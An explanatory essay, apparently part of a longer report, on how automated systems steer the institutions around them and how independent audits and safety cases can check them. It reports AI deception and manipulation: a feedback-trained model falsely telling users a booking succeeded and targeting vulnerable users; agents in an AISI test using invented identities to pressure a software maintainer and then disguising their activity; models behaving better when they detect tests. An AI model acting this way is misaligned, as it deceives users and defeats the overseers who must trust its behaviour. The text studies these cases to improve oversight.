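Steering can also emerge in software that does no planning. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies programs that improve their results by changing the data they will later receive. An incentive to do this is present if changing the data would improve performance, and it is hidden if the training method behaves as though the incentive were absent. Training often hides such incentives by scoring each action only on its immediate result.

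In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses it half a point now and gains it a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round's points should learn not to cooperate, and ordinary training produced that result. The researchers then added population-based training, in which an outer procedure trains many programs side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many of these programs cooperated, although the rewards had not changed. Another common learning method, without any outer procedure, produced mostly cooperative programs in three of five runs.

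A robotaxi company could create the same conditions by accident. It might run 20 versions of its software in 20 cities and each month copy the one with the fewest complaints. Even if no version plans ahead, one that happens to discourage complaints will spread.

Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program to a different copy of its environment after every step, so that any benefit from its influence would go to another program. This nearly eliminated steering in most versions of the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both readers' interests and which readers stayed.

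Engineers can easily run such tests before adopting a training method, and should repeat them whenever the method changes. A failure is a clear warning, but a pass is much weaker evidence. It is informative only if an incentive that stays hidden in a two-move game also stays hidden in a city, and the news simulation gives reason to doubt that it would.

### Reading incentives from a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, look for the incentive before anyone trains the system. They draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what, with separate symbols for the system's decision and its score. For the fire department, one chain of arrows is

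plan → share who complain → complaints → score.

A second chain runs from the plan through the number of blocked crews. The company wants the software to use this chain and not the first.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if it can affect its score through X. An analyst can check for one by taking the best plan and changing only X, to the value it would have had under a different plan. If the expected score changes, the incentive exists. Here the best plan is the form, which scores −12. Under "no change", the share who complain would have been 40%, and with that share the form would score −42. The software therefore has an incentive to control the share.

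Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to the score. If there is such a chain, some choices of numbers will create the incentive, so engineers have to look more closely. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if such a chain passes through the outcome.

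Engineers can test individual arrows, for example by introducing the form in half of the fire districts and counting complaints, but they have to assume that they have not left any arrows out. A company that regarded the form as an office expense might draw no arrow from it to complaints, and would then wrongly find no problem with the plan. Everitt and colleagues also acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of incentives and that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in diagrams. These relationships change when an institution rewrites its procedures.

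### Objectives that ignore a causal path

Once engineers have found an unwanted chain, they can try to stop the system from gaining reward through it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose this for "delicate state", meaning any part of the world whose right value is hard to specify and which deliberate action can easily damage. Their examples include political beliefs, and a fire crew's willingness to complain would also fit.

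They illustrate the idea with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point because the agent arrives too late. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. The redesigned agent calculates its score as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so pushing gains nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. It still responds to the person's position but has no reason to change it.

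In the fire department example, the company would score every plan as if 40% of blocked crews would complain. "No change" still scores −40 and the recovery drivers still score −34. The form drops to −42, the worst of the four, because it costs money and no longer gains any points to offset that. The override scores −26, so the software chooses it. Engineers can verify this part by giving the software pairs of plans that differ only in their effect on the share who complain, and checking that it scores them equally.

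But the override also reduces the share who complain to 10%, because crews who have moved a car themselves rarely report it. The software no longer has an incentive to reduce complaints, but it still does so as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm, and they regard proving stability as an open problem. In a simulated news service, their objective slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some.

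Designers also have to estimate what would have happened without the system's influence. They can simulate a trusted default policy, write a rule for how the delicate state usually develops, or assume it stays at its present value. Assuming the share stays at 40% would be wrong if the fire department was about to order crews to report every blockage. Experiments cannot in general isolate the effect along one path over more than one step, so designers need a good simulation or further assumptions.

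Rewarding the software for keeping the share at 40% would give it an incentive to obstruct a department that wanted to improve its own reporting. Krueger and colleagues make the same point about individuals, whose preferences should remain free to change in response to good arguments or evidence.

### Measuring how much influence a company has

A regulator may not have access to a company's objective or training method. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, offer a measure that requires neither. Let z(u) be the current behaviour of participant u, and z_f(u) what it would be if the company took action f. Performative power is

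P = the largest value, over all available actions f, of the average distance between z(u) and z_f(u).

Suppose each of ten fire districts files four complaints a month, but would file only one if the company introduced the form. The average change is three complaints per district, so P is at least 3. It could be higher, because another action might change the districts' behaviour more. Any single measured effect therefore gives a lower limit on P.

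The measure P also gives an upper limit on how much a company can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues use the theory of performative prediction to compare a company that fits its model to existing data with one that also considers how its model will change the data. The second company's average loss can be at most 4LP lower than the first's, where L is the most that the loss can change when behaviour changes by one unit. With L = 1 and P = 0.01, steering can reduce the average loss by no more than 0.04. A regulator who could show that P is this small would have little need to examine the company's incentives.

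In their theoretical model, a monopolist that can treat each person differently has the most power, and competition between two equivalent services can reduce that power to zero. Competition gives a fire department little such protection, because the department cannot move to streets with a different taxi company the way a video maker can move to a rival platform.

Hardt and colleagues suggest estimating P from existing studies of how much more often people click on an item in the top position. Extending those results to a whole population requires assuming that the system's effect on one person does not change how others respond, which is doubtful for fire captains because they talk to each other. In a city with one fire chief, nobody can observe what she would have done if the system had taken the other action. P also treats all influence alike, so a company that persuaded ten departments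 to change their procedures by publishing honest safety figures would register as powerful.

A company can influence people through what it discloses as well as what it does. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) models institutions that show people one decision rule and use another, so people adapt to a rule that does not decide their case. A tester can check for this by submitting cases and comparing the results with those the published rule would give, as long as the company does not recognise the test cases.

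### Systems trained on people's approval

Experiments on language models, which developers train partly on people's approval, support these concerns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed, and users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. After a few rounds of training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or asked whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Like the long complaint form, talking a user out of a trip leaves the fault in place but gives the user less reason to complain about it.

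In another setting the model played a therapist, and only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give it to those users and behaved properly with the rest. An auditor who sampled 100 users at random would have a 13% chance of missing every vulnerable user, and otherwise might see one or two bad conversations among many good ones. However, the researchers had written the vulnerable users' background descriptions to imply that they were gullible or dependent, and real users may give fainter clues.

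Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted deception, but because all the users were simulated, it does not show how often this happens with real people.

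Researchers disagree about how much this kind of training contributes to the related tendency to flatter users. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how training on human preferences can favour agreement over accuracy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that an earlier study found flattery in models without such training, but that the finding did not replicate on OpenAI's models. It also describes an analysis of preference data from the AI company Anthropic, in which agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. An official who rates an AI adviser by how satisfied she feels may therefore be rewarding agreement.

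Studies of real people show that influence is common but not how much of it is bad. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analysed conversations with OpenAI's chatbot and counted successful steering in 18.3% of turns and failed attempts in 24.6%, so about 43% of attempts succeeded. But the count includes people following the model's suggestions, many of which are useful.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that talking with language models temporarily shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns. The experiment assigned 50 American adults to each of four conditions. In three, people discussed a dilemma with a live model for up to ten minutes, and in the fourth they read a fixed answer. If such a shift can occur without anyone asking for it, removing a system's incentive to influence people will not remove the influence, as Farquhar and colleagues warned.

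*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these studies, distinguishes a model's attempts to manipulate people from the effects on them. It tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, America and India. The model argued for one side in conversations about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, the researchers gave it a covert goal and told it to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the same kind of goal without asking for such tactics, and told it not to deceive. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. The researchers recorded changes in belief and whether people would commit money.

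The model could change both beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded, and results differed between subjects and countries. A tester therefore cannot infer the damage from the number of manipulative phrases, or infer from changed opinions that the model used manipulation. All participants were individuals making their own decisions. A committee that keeps minutes and has lawyers and a second reader may be harder to sway, but no experiment described here measured that.

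### Pressure on a real maintainer

In July 2026, software agents put pressure on someone making a decision for an institution, although nobody had planned to test this. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had given agents a simulated hacking challenge, which it ran 122 times across seven models. It allowed live internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters to find out the most the models could do.

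According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. When others questioned the proposal in public, the agent altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

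In causal terms, a person's approval was a step between the agent's actions and the completion of its task. An honest agent would have treated a refusal as final, or as a reason to improve the code. AISI had neither told the agents to deceive anyone nor told them to leave outsiders alone. It also found that in some runs a faulty task description had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This only partly explains the behaviour, because agents did the same in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

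These figures do not show how often the models would act this way in ordinary use. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), but most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs were not independent. AISI cannot yet tell how far the agents treated the situation as fictional, and it warns that the conditions were unlike those of public use.

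The incident shows that a test can harm the institutions around it. AISI noticed the activity through general security monitoring and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It now plans tighter limits on internet access and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. A safer way to check whether an agent pressures officials is to use a closed copy of the project with paid volunteers as maintainers. The result then applies outside the test only if the agent treats the volunteers as it would treat strangers, and some systems behave differently under test.

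### How much influence is acceptable

Before engineers can check that a system does not steer institutions improperly, someone has to define which kinds of influence are improper. A rule against all influence would be unreasonable. A company that trains fire crews changes how they work. A company that answers every emergency call within California's 30-second limit may well persuade legislators that they don't need a stricter rule. Lobbying a city council is an open attempt to change an institution, and it is legal.

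Akbulut and colleagues judge influence by its method. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and leaves people free to weigh the evidence. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their reasoning, and on this view it wrongs them even if it fails. A tester can apply this standard before release by reading what the system writes. The invented identities in AISI's case would clearly fail it. The standard gives less guidance on the complaint form, which contains no false statement and makes no argument. It also does not cover sheer volume, as with the bug reports that led curl's maintainers to close their channel in July, which were mostly accurate.

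As Akbulut and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This avoids punishing clumsy but harmless attempts. But if a form discourages someone from complaining, the harm may be a fire engine that arrives four minutes late next year, and nobody may trace the delay back to the form. Small harms to many people could also add up, even if none is significant on its own.

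Others would ask what serves people in the long run. *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise language models for users' well-being, attributes flattery to training that rewards short-term approval. For a fire department, the test is whether it would still welcome the change a year later. That test would count against the form, which crews might accept at first because it looks official. But a department has no single point of view. The chief may like a falling complaint count that her crews know to be false, and residents have an interest that neither the chief nor the crews represent.

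The technical proposals imply their own standards for acceptable influence. Farquhar and colleagues would permit influence that the system has no incentive to exert, which allows the override and its side effect. A cap on performative power would limit the amount of influence by any method, including honest persuasion. Hardt and colleagues suggest the measure for competition policy, where the concern is how much power one company holds. It is better suited to that purpose than to judging a single plan.

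For public institutions, a narrower rule is easier to defend and test. A system should not score better by weakening an institution's ability to see what is happening or to refuse. This rule would allow open argument before a council, but not hiding a failed booking, discouraging complaints or wearing down a maintainer. It doesn't cover some bad influence, such as a misleading but open campaign, so the standard of rational persuasion is still necessary for those cases.

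The robotaxi company can check its plans against this rule by comparing complaints with the fire department's own dispatch records. If complaints per 100 blocked crews fall from 40 to 10 after a change, the company should investigate, even if total blockages have also fallen. The check would flag both the override and the form. The company would have to withdraw the form, but it could keep the override and have it automatically send the department a record of each use.

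## Who does the checking and what they gain from the result

Comparing complaints with the fire department's dispatch records exposes a misleading form only if the person making the comparison is willing to report the result. Suppose the robotaxi company gives the job to its manager for the city, whose bonus depends on adding cars. Without writing anything false, she can choose which months to compare, disregard late entries in the dispatch log, or finish the report after the permit hearing. An outside auditor who hopes for next year's contract has similar reasons to be lenient, as does a regulator who would have to explain why it approved the service.

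How much a pass is worth depends on how often the checker would also have passed a faulty system. Suppose half of the systems that companies submit are faulty, and checkers pass every sound one. If they also pass a faulty one with probability q, the chance that a system with a pass is faulty is

q / (1 + q).

This is about 5% for a strict checker with q = 0.05, 38% for a lenient one with q = 0.6, and 50% for one who passes everything, the same as before the test. The certificate looks identical in each case, so engineers who rely on it for validation have to estimate q, which depends partly on what the checker stands to gain.

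### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

To win approval in the United States, a diesel car had to pass a laboratory emissions test, run on rollers at a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that detected the test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running. The software ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, which spared Volkswagen the expense of controls that could work all the time. About eleven million cars worldwide had such software.

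In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them around California. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, paid for the work. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed laboratory tests. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year. It admitted the deception in September 2015, while regulators were refusing to approve its next models.

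Measuring the same gases in ordinary driving, on a route the manufacturer had not chosen, exposed the fault. Regulators could have done this years earlier, but they had little reason to look. Manufacturers ran most of the American approval tests themselves. In Europe they paid the test laboratories and could choose which country's authority approved a car, so a strict authority risked losing business to a lenient one. The European Union made road tests part of approval from 2017.

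### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated the plane was pitched up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise the fault and counter it within about four seconds. In its final form, MCAS moved the horizontal tail by 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees at a time. A pilot would have had to correct about 1.1 degrees of movement after four seconds and the full 2.5 after ten. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to react in a simulator in 2012 and had called the outcome catastrophic. Boeing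 did not report this to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the plane.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 company survey that the committee obtained, 39% of those who answered reported undue pressure. Boeing also had a financial reason not to examine pilots' reactions closely, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if the MAX required simulator training. Delegation does have a practical justification, since Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than the FAA's staff did, and the agency would have needed many more experts to do the work itself.

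A simulator trial with ordinary airline pilots who weren't told what would happen would have tested the assumption that pilots respond within four seconds. The trial needed to reproduce both the sensor failure and the several alarms it triggers. US accident investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests had moved the tail unexpectedly but left out those alarms. Someone outside Boeing should also have chosen the pilots and recorded their reaction times, because a Boeing employee had already seen a worrying result that never reached the FAA.

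### What Cruise told California

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had shown officials video that ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise said it had shown them the whole recording.

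Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. In several meetings, staff had tried to play the full video, but poor internet connections had probably interrupted it, and staff had not mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm found no proof that staff had meant to mislead anyone. Because Cruise chose and paid the investigators, their findings against the company are more convincing than the finding in its favour. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

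Officials would have discovered the omission if they had taken the complete video and sensor log directly from the car before hearing the company's account. Finding the technical fault required a different check, a track test with a dummy under the car after a collision. Cruise had a strong interest in how the first meetings went because two months earlier the state had allowed it to charge fares at all hours throughout San Francisco.

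### Auditors chosen by lot in Gujarat

Scandals like these do not show how common false reports are, or whether different incentives would reduce them. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured both in a two-year randomised trial in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, each heavily polluting plant there had been required to submit a yearly audit by a certified private firm that it chose and paid. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. But the plants that disclosed their audit fees paid an average of about 24,000 rupees, while travel and sampling cost an auditor roughly 26,000. At that price, an auditor who did the job properly would have lost money, so some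 probably never took all the samples.

The trial covered 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, and the researchers moved a random half to a new system. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

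Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. This figure depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the top 1% of readings, though they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance.

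The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because truthful audits gave plants a reason to clean up where penalties were likely. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50%.

### Why one reform might not be enough

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot separate their effects. A simple condition explains why they might need each other. Let B be what an auditor gains from a false report, p the chance of discovery and L the loss on discovery. Honesty pays if

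p × L > B.

Assigning auditors by lot reduces B, because a lenient auditor can no longer attract repeat business. Repeating the readings raises p, and better pay raises L, because the auditor has a more valuable job to lose. Higher pay alone would achieve little if p were close to zero, because an auditor could keep the money or share it with the plant.

There is some evidence on individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution jumped when bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own. Near the end of the trial, auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at plants under the old system, though Duflo and colleagues treat this second finding as tentative. They also warn that the gains might shrink over time if auditors began colluding with the people who repeat their readings.

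### Who chooses the auditors of AI companies

AI developers today mostly choose and pay their own evaluators, as Gujarat's plants did. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top grade from one agency could go to another. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place outside evaluators inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic then engaged the consultancy Accenture. Disputes about what the evaluators may publish have already begun.

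Kalkar and colleagues use "independent verification organisation" to mean a licensed body of experts that assesses whether an AI system meets stated requirements. They propose that companies pay compulsory fees into a common fund. An administrator independent of both companies and evaluators would assign each job under published rules and pay the evaluator for completing agreed stages of work. A company could object that an evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, but could not choose a replacement. A separate oversight body would license evaluators, review a sample of their work and withdraw licences.

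Illinois was the first American state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer of the most powerful models with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer publishes the report, with redactions to protect trade secrets and security.

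California enacted two laws on AI auditing in September 2026. Under the first, the state will set criteria by 2028 for designating verification organisations, and can later end a designation. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) allows the company being assessed to pay market rates, as long as payment does not depend on the result. No company has to hire an auditor, but a completed audit can count as evidence if someone later sues over harm. The second law creates a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

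The Trump administration has chosen a voluntary approach through an accord with leading AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues see the accord as an endorsement of the current arrangement, in which companies choose and pay their evaluators.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who can dismiss the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant, by hiring another; the regulator can withdraw certification |
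| Gujarat, trial | The researchers, by lot | A central pool | Not the plant; the regulator can withdraw certification |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | No rule in the act, so the developer can hire another the next year |
| California | The company, if it wants an audit | Usually the company | The company; the state can end a designation |
| White House accord | The company | The company | The company, since the accord is voluntary |
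| Proposed common fund | The fund's administrator | Companies, through compulsory fees | Not the company; the oversight body can withdraw a licence |

The enacted laws are closer to Gujarat's old system than to the reformed one. They forbid a company to pay an auditor more for a favourable result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to give one. Publication may make Illinois's system work better than Gujarat's old one, because other experts can criticise a weak report, but the redactions may remove the details they would need.

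The consequences of a bad report also matter, as they did in Gujarat. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the maximum first penalty is 0.2% of that revenue. Bad publicity or a lost contract could cost it far more, so the audit's influence may depend mainly on whether customers and insurers read it.

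The Illinois audit is also mostly verification. The auditor determines whether a developer has complied with the act, which includes following the developer's own safety framework. The act does not require the auditor to judge whether the framework is adequate for how people use the model. It also covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It would not normally cover an agent that pressures a software maintainer, or a project that receives so many reports that it closes its security channel.

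Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine systems where people use them and to limit each finding to a particular version, setting and group of users. An evaluation of a model drafting emails would not cover the same model screening job applicants. Their proposal deserves some scrutiny because all four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, and its compulsory fund would bring that field more work. Nobody has tried the scheme for AI, and several of the bodies it needs do not exist.

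### Models that behave differently under test

An honest auditor can still reach the wrong conclusion if the system behaves differently during the audit. Gujarat's plants knew when their auditor was coming, so they could switch on pollution controls for the day. Researchers have found that some language models can distinguish test conversations from real ones better than chance. Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a test, and some behave better when they do. When researchers suppressed internal signals associated with this suspicion, some models misbehaved more often.

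Volkswagen's engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests, but a language model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it. Nobody knows how much this distorts test results in general, partly because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. Auditors can reduce the problem by testing with real tasks from ordinary users, with their permission, and by comparing test results with logs from normal use. A developer who controls the audit may not give them access to those logs.

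### The case against outside audits

Outside audits cost money, which burdens small companies most. They can also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies release models about every two months on average, so a yearly audit may describe a model that the company has already replaced several times. They propose limiting compulsory evaluation to uses that could cause serious or irreversible harm, charging fees on a sliding scale and continuing checks after release. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues estimated extra costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of about $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive. No comparable estimate exists for AI, where audits cost more and the harm they prevent is harder to price.

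Lack of access is a more serious objection. A developer can limit what auditors see, how long they have and whether they may copy anything, often with good reason, because a leaked model or security flaw could do harm. The Illinois act lets developers restrict note-taking and require auditors to work on the premises. An audit under such conditions may amount to checking the company's own claims. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency could not give the state's auditors complete and timely data about its software because it depended on an outside developer for that data.

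They propose letting evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, and publishing that result as something other than a pass. A company would then gain less by withholding information. They also propose having an arbitrator settle disputes about access, and providing secure rooms for sensitive material. These measures should work for documents and logs. They help less when nobody recorded the relevant information, and what happens to a system's users and the institutions around them often goes unrecorded.

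Critics also expect companies to capture the auditors. Few people are qualified, and many of them have worked for the companies, know the staff or share their views on which risks matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that many experts own shares in AI companies. It recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before auditors can join a company they audited, and limits on selling other services to clients. A cap on the share of revenue an auditor may earn from one client is harder to apply because the industry has few large companies. An auditor with six equally large clients and no other work would earn about 17% of its revenue from each, which exceeds a cap of 15%.

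A common fund would remove the direct commercial tie but not the shared outlook, and it would create a powerful new administrator for companies to lobby. Still, the Gujarat results give some reason to think that financial ties matter a great deal by themselves, since the same audit firms reported differently when the payment arrangements changed.

Finally, evaluators who compete on price have an incentive to reduce a difficult question to a standard checklist, and a company can prepare for the checklist instead of improving its system. In Gujarat, the regulator considered audits so unreliable that it reviewed them mostly as a formality. Kalkar and colleagues would require evaluators to show that their methods can support their conclusions, but many questions about AI have no validated method yet. Evaluators carrying out a required audit might then report confidently on whatever is easy to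 measure, which could leave people less cautious than they would have been without the audit.

### Checking the checker

Validation teams can record another assumption, that the auditor is skilled and honest enough to find and report a serious fault. For each important test result, the team should also note who chose the test, who ran it, who could stop or delay publication, and what each of them would lose if the system failed. Boeing's four-second figure would have stood out in such a list because no outsider had measured it and Boeing, which supplied it, would lose money if pilots needed more training.

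Repeating a random sample of an auditor's work gives the claim a measure. If checkers repeat 20% of readings, chosen independently, the chance that at least one of n false readings is among them is

1 − 0.8ⁿ.

This is 67% for five false readings and 89% for ten. Pollution can change between visits, so one mismatch does not prove dishonesty. A consistent difference in the company's favour is much stronger evidence.

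AI evaluations are harder to repeat when experts disagree about the right answer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, where supervisors can mix test cases with known answers into an analyst's ordinary work. An AI company could let a trusted third party plant a known fault in the copy of its system that an auditor examines. If the auditor missed the fault, readers would have reason to trust the rest of the audit report less.

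A city could test a robotaxi company's auditor with real incidents instead of invented faults. Each quarter, the fire department would pick 20 cases from its dispatch records in which a robotaxi blocked a fire crew, without telling the company or the auditor which ones. It would then count how many appear in the auditor's report. If a careful auditor misses 5% of incidents, the chance of missing eight or more out of 20 is about three in a million, so the city would have good reason to investigate if the report contained only 12.

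The city can also look for the pattern that exposed Gujarat's auditors, a cluster of results just inside the limit. California's limit for answering emergency calls is 30 seconds. If the company reports far more answers at 28 or 29 seconds than at 31 or 32, someone may be adjusting the figures, or staff may be working to the deadline. The city can distinguish the two by timing its own calls.

The fire department has interests too. Crews who want fewer robotaxis on the street might record a brief delay as a blockage. The city may not be able to find a checker with no stake in the result, but it can use two whose interests conflict. If the company's log and the department's records both show that a car blocked an engine for four minutes, each party has confirmed something the other might have wanted to distort. If the records differ, the city can ask for the car's video.

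## The safety case and keeping it valid after release

A city that compares its own records of blocked fire engines with the company's also needs to know which result would make the company change its service. The company can commit to an answer in its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has a broad claim at the top, such as "This service does not make the city more dangerous." Narrower claims support the broad one, and proofs, simulations, trials and records support the narrower claims. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

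### One claim about fire engines

This is how a robotaxi company might set out one of the narrower claims. The figures are invented.

| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Our cars block at most two emergency vehicles per 100,000 trips |
| Evidence | A year of records from a similar city; track tests with fire engines; a trial with 50 cars |
| Recorded assumptions | Crews report every blockage; police still move stalled cars |
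| Known doubts | Crews may ignore short delays; the fleet has doubled since the trial |
| Safety performance indicator | Blocked vehicles per 100,000 trips each month, from crews' reports to the fire department |
| Action | At five, the head of operations finds the cause within a week. At seven, the company also halves the number of cars on the street until it knows the cause |

A safety performance indicator is a measured quantity whose value shows whether a claim in the case still holds. Suppose the fleet makes 100,000 trips a month and blocks seven emergency vehicles in March. If the true average is two and blockages happen independently, the chance of exactly k in a month is

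e^(−2) × 2ᵏ / k!

and the chance of seven or more is about 0.5%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation, unless most of the seven happened on one night. A single power cut can block several engines at once, which breaks the assumption of independence and makes high counts more common than the formula predicts.

With a true average of two a month, chance alone would produce a count of five or more about once in 19 months, and seven or more about once in 18 years. A company with 50 such indicators and an alarm threshold of seven would get a false alarm every four or five months, and its managers might learn to ignore the alarms.

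The higher threshold is also slow to detect a moderate deterioration. If the true rate doubled to four blockages a month, the monthly count would reach seven only 11% of the time. A six-month total detects the change more reliably. The company would expect 12 blockages in six months and could act at 23, a total it would reach only 0.3% of the time if the rate had not changed. If the rate had doubled, the total would reach 23 about 61% of the time. Collecting that total takes half a year, so a company needs both the monthly and the six-month threshold.

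### More blockages or more reports

Suppose the count rose to seven just after the city gave fire crews a button in the cab for reporting blocked streets, replacing a telephone line. Crews may be reporting a larger share of the blockages that were already happening. The company can check this by using its cars' logs to list the times they stood in the way of a vehicle with its siren on.

| | Three months before the button | Three months after |
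|---|---|---|
| Blockages that crews reported | 6 | 21 |
| Blockages in the cars' logs | 20 | 20 |
| Blockages on both lists | 4 | 14 |
| Estimated total | 6 × 20 / 4 = 30 | 21 × 20 / 14 = 30 |

Before crews had the button, they reported four of the 20 blockages in the logs, or 20%, so their six reports correspond to about 30 blockages. Afterwards they reported 70%, so their 21 reports also correspond to about 30, and the hazard did not change.

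This estimate works only if being on one list does not make a blockage more likely to be on the other. Long blockages are probably often on both, which would make the true totals higher than 30. The company can also separately count blockages of more than five minutes, which crews would probably have reported by telephone anyway. If that count stays steady while the count of shorter ones rises, the button is the more likely explanation for the increase.

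But the company cannot then restore the claim and carry on. Thirty blockages in 300,000 trips is ten per 100,000, so the claim of two per 100,000 was false from the start. The company missed this because it assumed that crews report every blockage.

### What standards and laws require

| Instrument | Duties after release | Status |
|---|---|---|
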